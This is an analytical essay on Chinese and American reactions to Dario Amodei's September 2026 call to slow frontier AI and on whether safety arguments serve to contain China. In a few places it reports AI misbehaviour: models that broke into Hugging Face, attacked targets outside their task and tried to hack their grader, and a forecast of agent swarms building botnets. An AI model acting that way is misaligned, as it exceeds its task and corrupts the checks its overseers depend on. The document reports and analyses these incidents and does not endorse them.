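From 2024 to the summer of 2026, these leaders mostly cited China as a reason to keep building. This counts against the pretext claim, because people who needed the dangers of AI as an excuse for restraining China would hardly have spent two years openly demanding the restraints on other grounds.

### Amodei's essay of September 2026

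On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* ("Dario Amodei calls for slowing down AI development"), Puel (2026) treats this as a reversal, since Amodei had argued in January that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried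 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting the training of models. He considered a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

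He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made agreement difficult. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

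In addition to these steps, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, pursue smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights. If carried out well, he wrote, the measures would slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Global Times quoted that sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

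*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes Amodei on why he feared a Chinese lead. He said that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Even if these projects avoided those risks, he said, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

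The military argument is ordinary security reasoning, and a Chinese strategist could make the same one about the United States. Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts it more than he demonstrates it, since drones also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers. The argument about carelessness is weaker, because the worst incident in Amodei's own essay happened at an American company. Amodei's argument about verification is stronger, because neither government can easily see what the other is training. If the United States held back because it trusted China to do the same, and China did not, the consequences could be very serious.

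Bauschard also explains how export controls fit with the slowdown. In Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could overtake them. If American companies led by six months, they could spend up to six months on safety before China drew level. If export controls extended the lead to eighteen months, they could spend another year. Holding China back is thus meant to allow time for safety work. The containment reading is that the safety arguments exist to hold China back, but a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy chips has little reason to care which is true.

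Chinese critics say that Amodei wants to secure the lead first and negotiate afterwards. He did not quite say that, since he wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". But according to a summary by Guancha.cn, a nationalist news site, he also wanted any global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term. So talks with China could start at any time, but that lead would not be negotiable, at least for now.

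Amodei told CBS the next day that all sides should try to eventually agree on a speed limit for AI, though he did not know whether this was possible. In the same round of publicity, he said he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

### Replies from state media and ministries

The Global Times responded within a day in *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at China's AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War playbook"). It accused Amodei of hiding many containment clauses in his essay. It said he wanted to throttle China's technology to open up a gap, and only then negotiate, with conditions, over slowing down together. The newspaper conceded that rapid progress in AI had brought safety risks and the danger of losing control, which it called problems for all humanity. But it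 said his real purpose was to preserve Washington's monopoly on frontier AI and shut China out of global AI governance.

The concession means that even this combative newspaper did not accuse Amodei of inventing the danger. The newspaper was right that the measures were meant to contain China, but wrong that he concealed them. The charge of exclusion also fits poorly with its own summary, which says he wants to negotiate with China. Its best argument was that China supplies so much of the world's AI, and so much of it openly, that a slowdown without China would have little effect. Amodei agrees, and wrote that global pacing will require Chinese cooperation.

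The next day the newspaper published the longer report that quoted him on widening the lead. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow the country down. A country can in principle do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on missiles while trying to outdo each other. But the Soviet Union did not rely on American factories for its missiles and had much less to lose from American export controls than Chinese AI companies do.

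Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, looked for commercial motives. He said that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. Liu still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

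Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Anthropic does compete with them, but Amodei proposed denying chips to China in October 2024, three months before R1 made Chinese models a serious commercial threat. This timing suggests that competition was not his main motive, though it may have strengthened a conviction he already held.

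Much of the newspaper's case for a commercial motive came from Western sources. It cited the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press, and quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Someone can therefore distrust Anthropic's motives without believing that the West is trying to contain China.

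The Foreign Ministry's reply was shorter and vaguer. Asked about the essay on 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan reported. Guo did not say whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China, and Amodei had expressed both. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) mentions the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warning about a Chinese advantage as background. It also reports that Guo, in the same answer, called for all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. Because the remark is ambiguous, it is poor evidence that Beijing regards loss of control as a fiction, especially as Xi Jinping was about to say in Washington that AI must remain under human control.

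It is doubtful that the Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei. Stan reports that it called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and remarks that the ministry treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy. But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) links the ministry's comments to American accusations of distillation, and so do Castillo and Chan. If the ministry was answering those accusations, its charge of hegemony was aimed at the American government and does not show how it interpreted Amodei's essay.

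### Commentators who believe the warnings

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times with a very large online following, took Amodei's safety concerns more seriously than the newspaper's experts did. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) ("Hu Xijin: Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI"), he says he believes Amodei wants to remove a real risk by slowing down. He mentions acquaintances who install AI agents only on a separate computer because they fear the agents will steal their bank passwords. He thinks such risks have become real inside Anthropic's and OpenAI's laboratories, and that this forced Amodei to speak out.

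But Hu also thinks Amodei wants to solve two problems at once. American companies have trouble controlling their agents, and they face competition from Chinese models that are perhaps three to six months behind and far cheaper. A slowdown combined with chip controls would help with both. Hu describes the aim of restraining China as "open, and strong", which is more accurate than the Global Times' talk of hidden clauses. He adds that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so Chinese readers should ask what Washington could do with a slowdown, whatever Amodei intended.

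Hu clearly states the biased-remedy claim here, though he has good reason to prefer the pretext claim. He says that even Altman has not publicly attacked Chinese open models, but OpenAI had called DeepSeek state-controlled in its March 2025 submission. He also dismisses as nonsense the idea that open models are riskier, although anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to strip out its safeguards. Hu is a retired editor and does not speak for the government, but his post shows that a Chinese nationalist can accept the danger and still complain just as strongly.

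The columnist She Zongming made a different objection in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* (2026) ("AI is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei is no Wang Chongyang"). The title refers to a martial arts novel by Jin Yong in which fighters kill one another over a manual of secret techniques. Wang Chongyang wins it in a contest and locks it away, forbidding even his own disciples to study it. She Zongming finds the worries about superintelligent AI well founded but argues that Amodei is not in Wang's position. Wang could end the fighting because the other schools respected him, everyone accepted him as an arbiter, and he did not sell manuals for a living, whereas Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

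The objection She raises would apply equally if Anthropic were French, so it isn't really a version of the containment reading. It is also easier to address, since an arbiter with no product to sell could resolve it, while Hu's complaint would last as long as the chip controls.

### The engineers and Liu Shengyu's post

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a personal blog post that spread quickly on the Chinese internet. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run fast on a chip, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he keeps working because he thinks other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

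Liu imagines two futures. In one, AI raises everyone's standard of living and society approaches communism. He stops his description there because he worries that censors will not pass the rest. In the other, which resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share their best models. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. He stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

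Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suspects that Liu saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system. Several Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down. Comments on platforms popular with Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". But people who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, and those who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet.

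Liu fears a company more than a country. He takes the power of AI for granted, so his post doesn't claim that the danger is a pretext. His reason for carrying on, that others would continue regardless, is very close to the one Amodei gave in January for not slowing down. Two people who reason like this might both stop if each could see that the other had stopped. But Liu's answer to concentrated power is to release models openly, and many Western safety researchers consider the open release of very powerful models dangerous in itself.

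In October 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models, explained why he had moved to Google DeepMind. He attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to Anthropic's anti-China statements, though he believed that most of his colleagues at the company disagreed with them.

Zhang sees a wider change behind such reactions. Chinese engineers built their careers in an international field and assumed that Americans shared their optimism about technology and their practical interest in business. They are now discovering that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Zhang fears that these engineers, who have closer contact with American AI researchers than any other Chinese group, are concluding that hostility to China is the Americans' only motive.

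She thinks political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They search company accounts and opinion polls for the interests behind American statements, and often expect to find a coordinated plot. She traces this habit to the Maoist decades. She doesn't fault their methods, but she thinks they underestimate how deeply many Americans believe what they say and how much Americans fight among themselves. That summer, at a machine learning conference in Seoul, she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had spent years around the industry. Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarianism and expects AI to multiply national power, so he wants democracies to dominate AI. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

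One conversation is not much evidence, but Amodei's record supports Zhang's view of him. He has made broadly the same argument since 2024, under two administrations, and his company gave up revenue for it. Suspicion of plots is less distinctively Chinese than Zhang suggests, since Palihapitiya also looks for a commercial scheme behind the essay.

AI company leaders who sincerely believe AI is dangerous are not inventing the danger as a pretext, but they may still want to contain China. A sincere believer in democratic dominance has a stronger and more lasting reason to hold China back than a businessman protecting his margins, who might change his mind if the Chinese market became attractive enough. If Chinese analysts took Amodei at his word, they would probably find his warnings about AI more credible but also become more suspicious of his intentions toward China.

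### The three claims and the text of the essay

The essay gives very little support to the claim that safety arguments are a pretext for containing China. Amodei states that he wants to slow China and justifies this mainly by citing military danger, so he does not need to hide that aim. His account of loss of control also reflects badly on American companies, including his own. He may still be exaggerating the danger. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and as Liu Shaoshan pointed out, seeming dangerous can raise a company's value. The botnet forecast offers a partial test, because researchers can measure whether agents have acquired the necessary abilities by September 2027. If no attack occurs, that would prove little, since Amodei predicted only what a swarm could do.

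The claim that the remedies are biased fits much better, though some are more one-sided than others. Any careful developer, in China or elsewhere, should protect its model weights from theft. A crackdown on distillation protects American companies' property, but it may also stop dangerous capabilities from spreading without safeguards. The ban on chips and chipmaking tools is plainly one-sided, since it would apply to a Chinese laboratory however safely it behaved, and none of the three steps gives the laboratory a way to earn access.

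In Amodei's defence, he asks American companies to accept outside evaluators and a speed limit before China has agreed to anything. Some Western critics consider even this too generous, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The gap would indeed shrink if American companies slowed down and Washington did not tighten the controls. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, but his administration tightened the controls in November, so Chinese companies were hurt by one part of the programme without getting the slowdown that might have helped them.

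The claim that Amodei's proposal would freeze the American lead understates what he asks for. He promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he expects the controls to widen that lead. Bauschard sees a danger in this for Americans too. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

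Amodei has since become more conciliatory in tone, but his terms have changed less. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and applauded a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said in December he would support one only if it were global and verifiable and included China. Verification would address American fears of being cheated, but China would still fear having to stop while it was behind.

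## How the US turn from safety to dominance changed the argument

Until January 2025, the US government often used the language of AI safety that Chinese critics distrusted. Within six months of Donald Trump's return to office, dominance had replaced safety as the stated aim of US AI policy, but his administration kept most of the restrictions on selling technology to China. This shift is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether safety was an excuse for containing China, because it removed the alleged excuse.

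### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He did not issue a fuller order on AI until June 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

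Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and noted that an earlier summit had "safety" in its title, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the leading companies and paralyse a very promising technology. The Spectator's *Read* begins with his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

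Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance complained about the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening "three-way rift" over AI. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* quotes him as saying that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He didn't name China, but few listeners can have missed the reference. Fox Business' *Vance tells world leaders AI must be 'free from ideological bias'* reports that he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and that the United States did not sign the summit statement. So Vance dismissed safety and defended technology restrictions in the same speech, but his reasons for dismissing safety were European regulation and the power of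 big companies, which had little to do with China.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security". Like Chinese critics of Western AI safety arguments, he was alleging a pretext, but he was talking about his own country's rules. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is lost in Chinese, which uses the same word for "safety" and "security". The China AI Safety and Development Association still has "safety" in its English name.

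The renamed American centre continued to test models, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick cited the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The finding is plausible, since Alex Colville's informal tests for the China Media Project pointed the same way. But Washington was now publicising a Chinese company's failures after it had stopped requiring American companies to report their safety tests. Of the administration's actions that year, this is the critics' best example of safety serving competition.

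The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed on 23 July 2025. It opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Asia Times counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan and quotes its prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards. Wang Xiujun had told a Chinese standards committee much the same in 2016. In the plan, the White House also asked agencies to enforce the chip controls more strictly and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that make rules for AI.

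The plan still included some safety work, although a Chinese official who read only its title, *Winning the Race*, would not have known this. It recommended research into how AI systems reach their decisions and how to control them, as well as tests of whether frontier models could help people make weapons.

### Chinese commentary before and after

Before 2025, Chinese critics complained mostly about exclusion, one-sided rules and the denial of chips. Xi Jinping did so in his *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, as did Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi in an article on military AI that year, and Gao Longxu in November 2024, writing about the network of safety institutes. None of them said the dangers were invented. Clear Chinese statements from those years that AI safety was a pretext for containing China are hard to find.

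Chinese policymakers were meanwhile becoming more interested in safety, as Sheehan had observed by August 2024. A specialist whom the China Media Project interviewed around then thought Beijing had come to see AI governance as an issue of "national power, and geopolitical positioning", rather than mainly a matter of managing public opinion. The specialist pointed to a decision by the Party's Central Committee that summer, which called for a system to supervise AI safety. It was the first document of that rank to refer to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control.

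In the same week that Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter on Chinese safety work, lists the warning first among the main developments of early 2025. Ding had probably planned it before Trump took office, so it is not good evidence that he was reacting to Trump. In February China signed the Paris statement and launched its safety association.

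Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily, was angrier that March in the Global Times column *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025). He compared American warnings about Chinese AI with the CoCom embargo and said the United States feared a "stronger, more open and more influential China". He wrote that China was using AI for healthcare, supply chains and driverless cars while Americans obsessed over AI in warfare, and that this exposed their aggressive intentions, but he did not mention the Chinese military's interest in AI.

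Ding Gang's column contains almost nothing about accidents or loss of control. The fear he calls hysterical is of Chinese AI, not AI in general. He could therefore repeat the charge of containment without mentioning safety, which Vance had also set aside a few weeks earlier. This suggests that the suspicion of containment never depended much on what Americans said about safety.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the US released its plan, China announced its own action plan and promised to guide the safe development of AI worldwide. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of other countries.

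By September 2026 the contrast between the governments was much sharper. Chinese authorities published a third edition of their AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and AI that improves itself. According to The News International, the researcher Gabriel Wagner said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. In the same week, Trump called fears of extinction a hoax.

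The charge that safety is a pretext was never the main Chinese one before 2025, and it grew louder in September 2026, long after Washington had given up the safety argument. The US turn therefore didn't quite replace it with the charge that Washington is the irresponsible power. By September 2026, the pretext charge was aimed at companies. Li Yong, a trade researcher, said the technology giants cited runaway AI as a "face-saving excuse" because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

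Chinese writers usually accused the Americans of irresponsibility for shutting China out, and seldom for neglecting safety. A Global Times editorial on Amodei's essay argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Criticism of Trump for scrapping Biden's safety rules is much less common. With Xi about to visit Washington, editors had a diplomatic reason for restraint. They may also have had a domestic one, because Beijing cannot easily criticize another government for rushing AI when China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the spread of AI a main development strategy and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

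China increasingly presented itself as a defender of safety, but it had published its Initiative and the first edition of its framework before Trump returned, so the American turn did not start this. China's position changed less than the American one, which made China look like the more cautious power. It is unclear whether China would also act more cautiously. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that neither government seemed prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

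### Was safety never the reason, or never the state's?

A Chinese critic can infer from the US turn from safety to dominance that safety was never the real reason for the restrictions, while an American safety researcher can infer that the people who warned about AI and the people who wrote the trade rules were separate all along.

Both could be right about the chip rules of 2022 and 2023, which officials had justified on military grounds. Safety was not the reason for those rules, and nobody used it as an excuse for them.

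The diffusion framework of January 2025 is a harder case, because officials did give safety reasons for it. The Trump administration's decision to drop it is evidence of what Trump's officials believed, and they had not written it. On the day he revoked the AI order, Trump also ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. That doesn't show that President Obama joined the agreement in bad faith, and China kept building solar panels rather than concluding that climate change was a hoax. Elections change what governments believe, and this more ordinary explanation fits the dates well.

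"Separate" can also be too strong a word. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the chip controls at Biden's National Security Council, later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, a company that lobbies for tighter controls. A suspicious reader could see a division of labour in which the company supplies the warnings and the government writes the rules. The move is reasonable to ask about, but it proves little, because people who agree about China also tend to hire one another.

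Anthropic's later conflict with the US government is the best evidence that the two are not partners in a joint campaign. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that the administration temporarily banned one of the more advanced ones. Trump boasted of stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. But this is evidence only about the Trump years, and a critic could still believe that the company and the government worked together under Biden.

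Records from the drafting of the diffusion framework would help settle that. They could show that officials chose the thresholds to preserve a lead and added the safety passages at the end, which would greatly strengthen the first inference, or that specialists in AI risk argued over the thresholds from the start, which would weaken it just as much. Governments usually keep such records closed for decades, although Congress can ask for them.

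An offer to China would test people's motives sooner. If a Chinese laboratory agreed to admit foreign inspectors and meet strict safety standards in return for advanced chips, people who mainly feared loss of control would have to take this seriously, while those who mainly wanted to protect the American lead would refuse. The test is imperfect, because someone who feared both accidents and the Chinese military might refuse because of the military. Amodei's proposal contains no such exchange, and Trump has shown no interest in one. If a later administration starts talking about safety again, whether its first rules bind American laboratories or only foreign ones will also be evidence of its motives.

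### Trump's answer to the slowdown

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post he attributed the worries to the United States' lead over every other country, and warned against killing "the Golden Goose". *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Trump also questioned why industry leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them.

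Trump did not explain how China was involved in the "conspiracy" he alleged, which included neighbours who disliked data centres as well as people who feared extinction. His irritation more likely came from domestic politics. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and in a Gallup poll that March nearly half of respondents strongly opposed having AI data centres built near them. AI construction had also produced a large share of the economic growth in his second term, and share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slowdown.

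Other Republicans made the case more calmly. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they created but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who sided with Amodei, said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

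Meeting Xi did not change Trump's mind. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But on 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to those about global warming. Asked about cooperating with China, he said he "would rather not integrate" because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By 2 October he had rejected further calls to work with China on AI safety, while announcing a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

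### One proposal, two complaints

Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump said that a slowdown would benefit China, and Chinese state media called it a strategy for containing China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Hsiao (2026) concluded in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that these responses left little common ground for the coordination Amodei wanted.

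The complaints in Washington and Beijing were mostly about different parts of Amodei's proposal, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Trump objected to limits on American companies, which on their own would help Chinese laboratories catch up, while the Global Times objected to stricter chip controls, which on their own would leave those laboratories further behind. Amodei had proposed both together. Each side focused on the part that would put it at a disadvantage and seems to have doubted that the other part would ever happen.

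"No company will actually slow down," Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." If he is right, the American concession in the proposal means nothing and only the chip controls are left. American opponents of a slowdown make the same argument about China. Amodei himself told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

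The experts whom Qi interviewed tried to explain why Trump would oppose a slowdown if it were a plan to contain China. They said that "slow down" and "no moratorium" both expressed a wish to preserve American hegemony. They are largely right about what Trump and Amodei want, since both have said they want the United States to stay ahead. But this does not explain the warnings, because the two men disagree about whether the danger exists. And if Americans who want to race and Americans who want to slow down are both containing China, it is difficult to think of anything an American could say about AI that would count against the containment theory.

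Qi also cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. This is consistent with the suspicion that American companies are nervous, and hard to reconcile with Trump's claim to be leading by a lot. But it also weakens the claim that a freeze would lock in an American lead, because freezing such a small gap would do China little harm. Chinese critics who fear a freeze would have a stronger argument if they cited the gap in compute, which is much larger.

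Some American and Chinese critics distrusted the proposal for the same reason. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him with approval. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that these companies could afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers could. Vance had made a similar argument in Paris about restrictions that benefit incumbents.

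The newspaper's other evidence was that Anthropic had not slowed down. The company had made computing deals worth more than $180 billion, over half of it promised to Amazon over ten years, and the essay appeared a day after news of its plans to sell shares. The timing looks convenient, but Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown because he believed that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a rival. Buying computing power in the meantime is consistent with that belief, and also with insincerity. Whether Anthropic slows down once its competitors agree to do so would be better evidence, but they have not yet agreed.

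Both governments have been hostile to the proposal, but it would favour the United States if both carried it out as written, because Amodei expects the chip controls to widen the US lead. Since both object, neither government's complaint is a reliable guide to who would gain. If Beijing had shared Trump's view that a slowdown was a gift to China, it would presumably have been more welcoming.

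## How common the containment reading is

Nobody has measured how many people in China believe that Western AI safety arguments serve to hold the country back. Pollsters have asked the Chinese public about American intentions in general, and researchers have collected Chinese scientists' views on AI risk, but hardly anyone has studied the two together. The closest measurement is a study of Chinese media from May 2026, which found much less hostility than one would expect from the quarrel over Amodei's essay that September.

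### Duff's count of Chinese articles

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, analyses more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays. "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) argues for preserving US dominance through a Manhattan Project for AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) argues that states might deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) imagines a race between the United States and China. The fourth is Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". A Chinese reader looking for signs of containment would find plenty in these essays, so they are a fairly hard test of Chinese goodwill.

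Of the 61 primary sources, 52 (85 per cent) were neutral, taking no position on the essay's claims. Duff does not say how many of the other nine were friendly and how many were hostile. Even if all nine had accused the Americans of trying to hold China back, they would make up 15 per cent of the sample.

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 26 of the sources (43 per cent) mentioned it, nearly always in passing. Duff found a little over 20 sources each on "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". The theme came up in 60 per cent of those on "AI 2027", or 12 or 13 sources, and in 18 per cent of those on Amodei's essay, or about four. Unless some sources covered several essays, the other nine or ten mentions came from the 13 sources on "Situational Awareness" and the six on "Superintelligence Strategy".

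A gap of eight or nine articles is small, but chance alone would rarely produce it in groups of this size. The most likely explanation is that the race is the plot of "AI 2027" and is hard to leave out of a summary. Amodei's remarks on the Chinese Communist Party are riskier to print and easier to cut without harming the rest.

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" each had a total readership of over a million, and that the other two each had hundreds of thousands of readers. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer website, threads about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. Views overstate the number of readers, since one person can open a page several times, but the audience clearly extended beyond specialists.

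Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he was already one of the best-known advocates of denying chips to China.

Many of the writers removed or softened passages critical of China. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Another account discussed the misuse of AI to seize power without mentioning that Amodei had China's government in mind. AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027". Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of "The Adolescence of Technology" but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat.

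Duff attributes the cuts mainly to authors and editors censoring themselves, because the original essays were freely accessible in China and some articles openly discussed the passages on China. Readers of technology news may also care more about new models than about geopolitics.

### Why neutral coverage is weak evidence of trust

Neutral coverage of Amodei's essay is good evidence that the writer found it worth reading and did not think it needed a rebuttal, which counts against the idea that everyone in China dismisses such warnings as propaganda. It is weak evidence of what the writer thinks of Amodei's motives, because a journalist can summarise him accurately while believing that he wants to cripple Chinese industry.

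The sample also includes only writing that discusses at least one of the four essays. People who thought the essays were a waste of time mostly didn't write about them, and an angry column about chip controls would have been left out if it didn't mention one. State-affiliated coverage was scarce, so the study is mostly about commercial technology and financial media, though The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

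The cuts are a more serious problem because they removed the material most likely to provoke suspicion. The version of "The Adolescence of Technology" on Wall Street News would have shown readers an American's concern about authoritarian misuse of AI in general, which gave them less reason to take offence. Some of the sympathy Duff found may therefore have been a response to the edited version.

In May, Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. By mid-September state media had at least a common line on Amodei, but they did not treat every Western warning about AI as an attempt at containment. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report of 10 September about three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. The newspaper relayed the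 warning from the American site Axios without accusing anyone of an ulterior motive. Three days later it attacked Amodei's essay as a Cold War playbook. The essay described much the same danger as the researchers had, but it also proposed a remedy that included tighter chip controls.

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), another Global Times report, appeared on 14 September. The experts interviewed blamed Washington's anxiety about China for distorting its priorities. One said that no winner could escape the risks of AI, so that expert probably thinks the risks are real.

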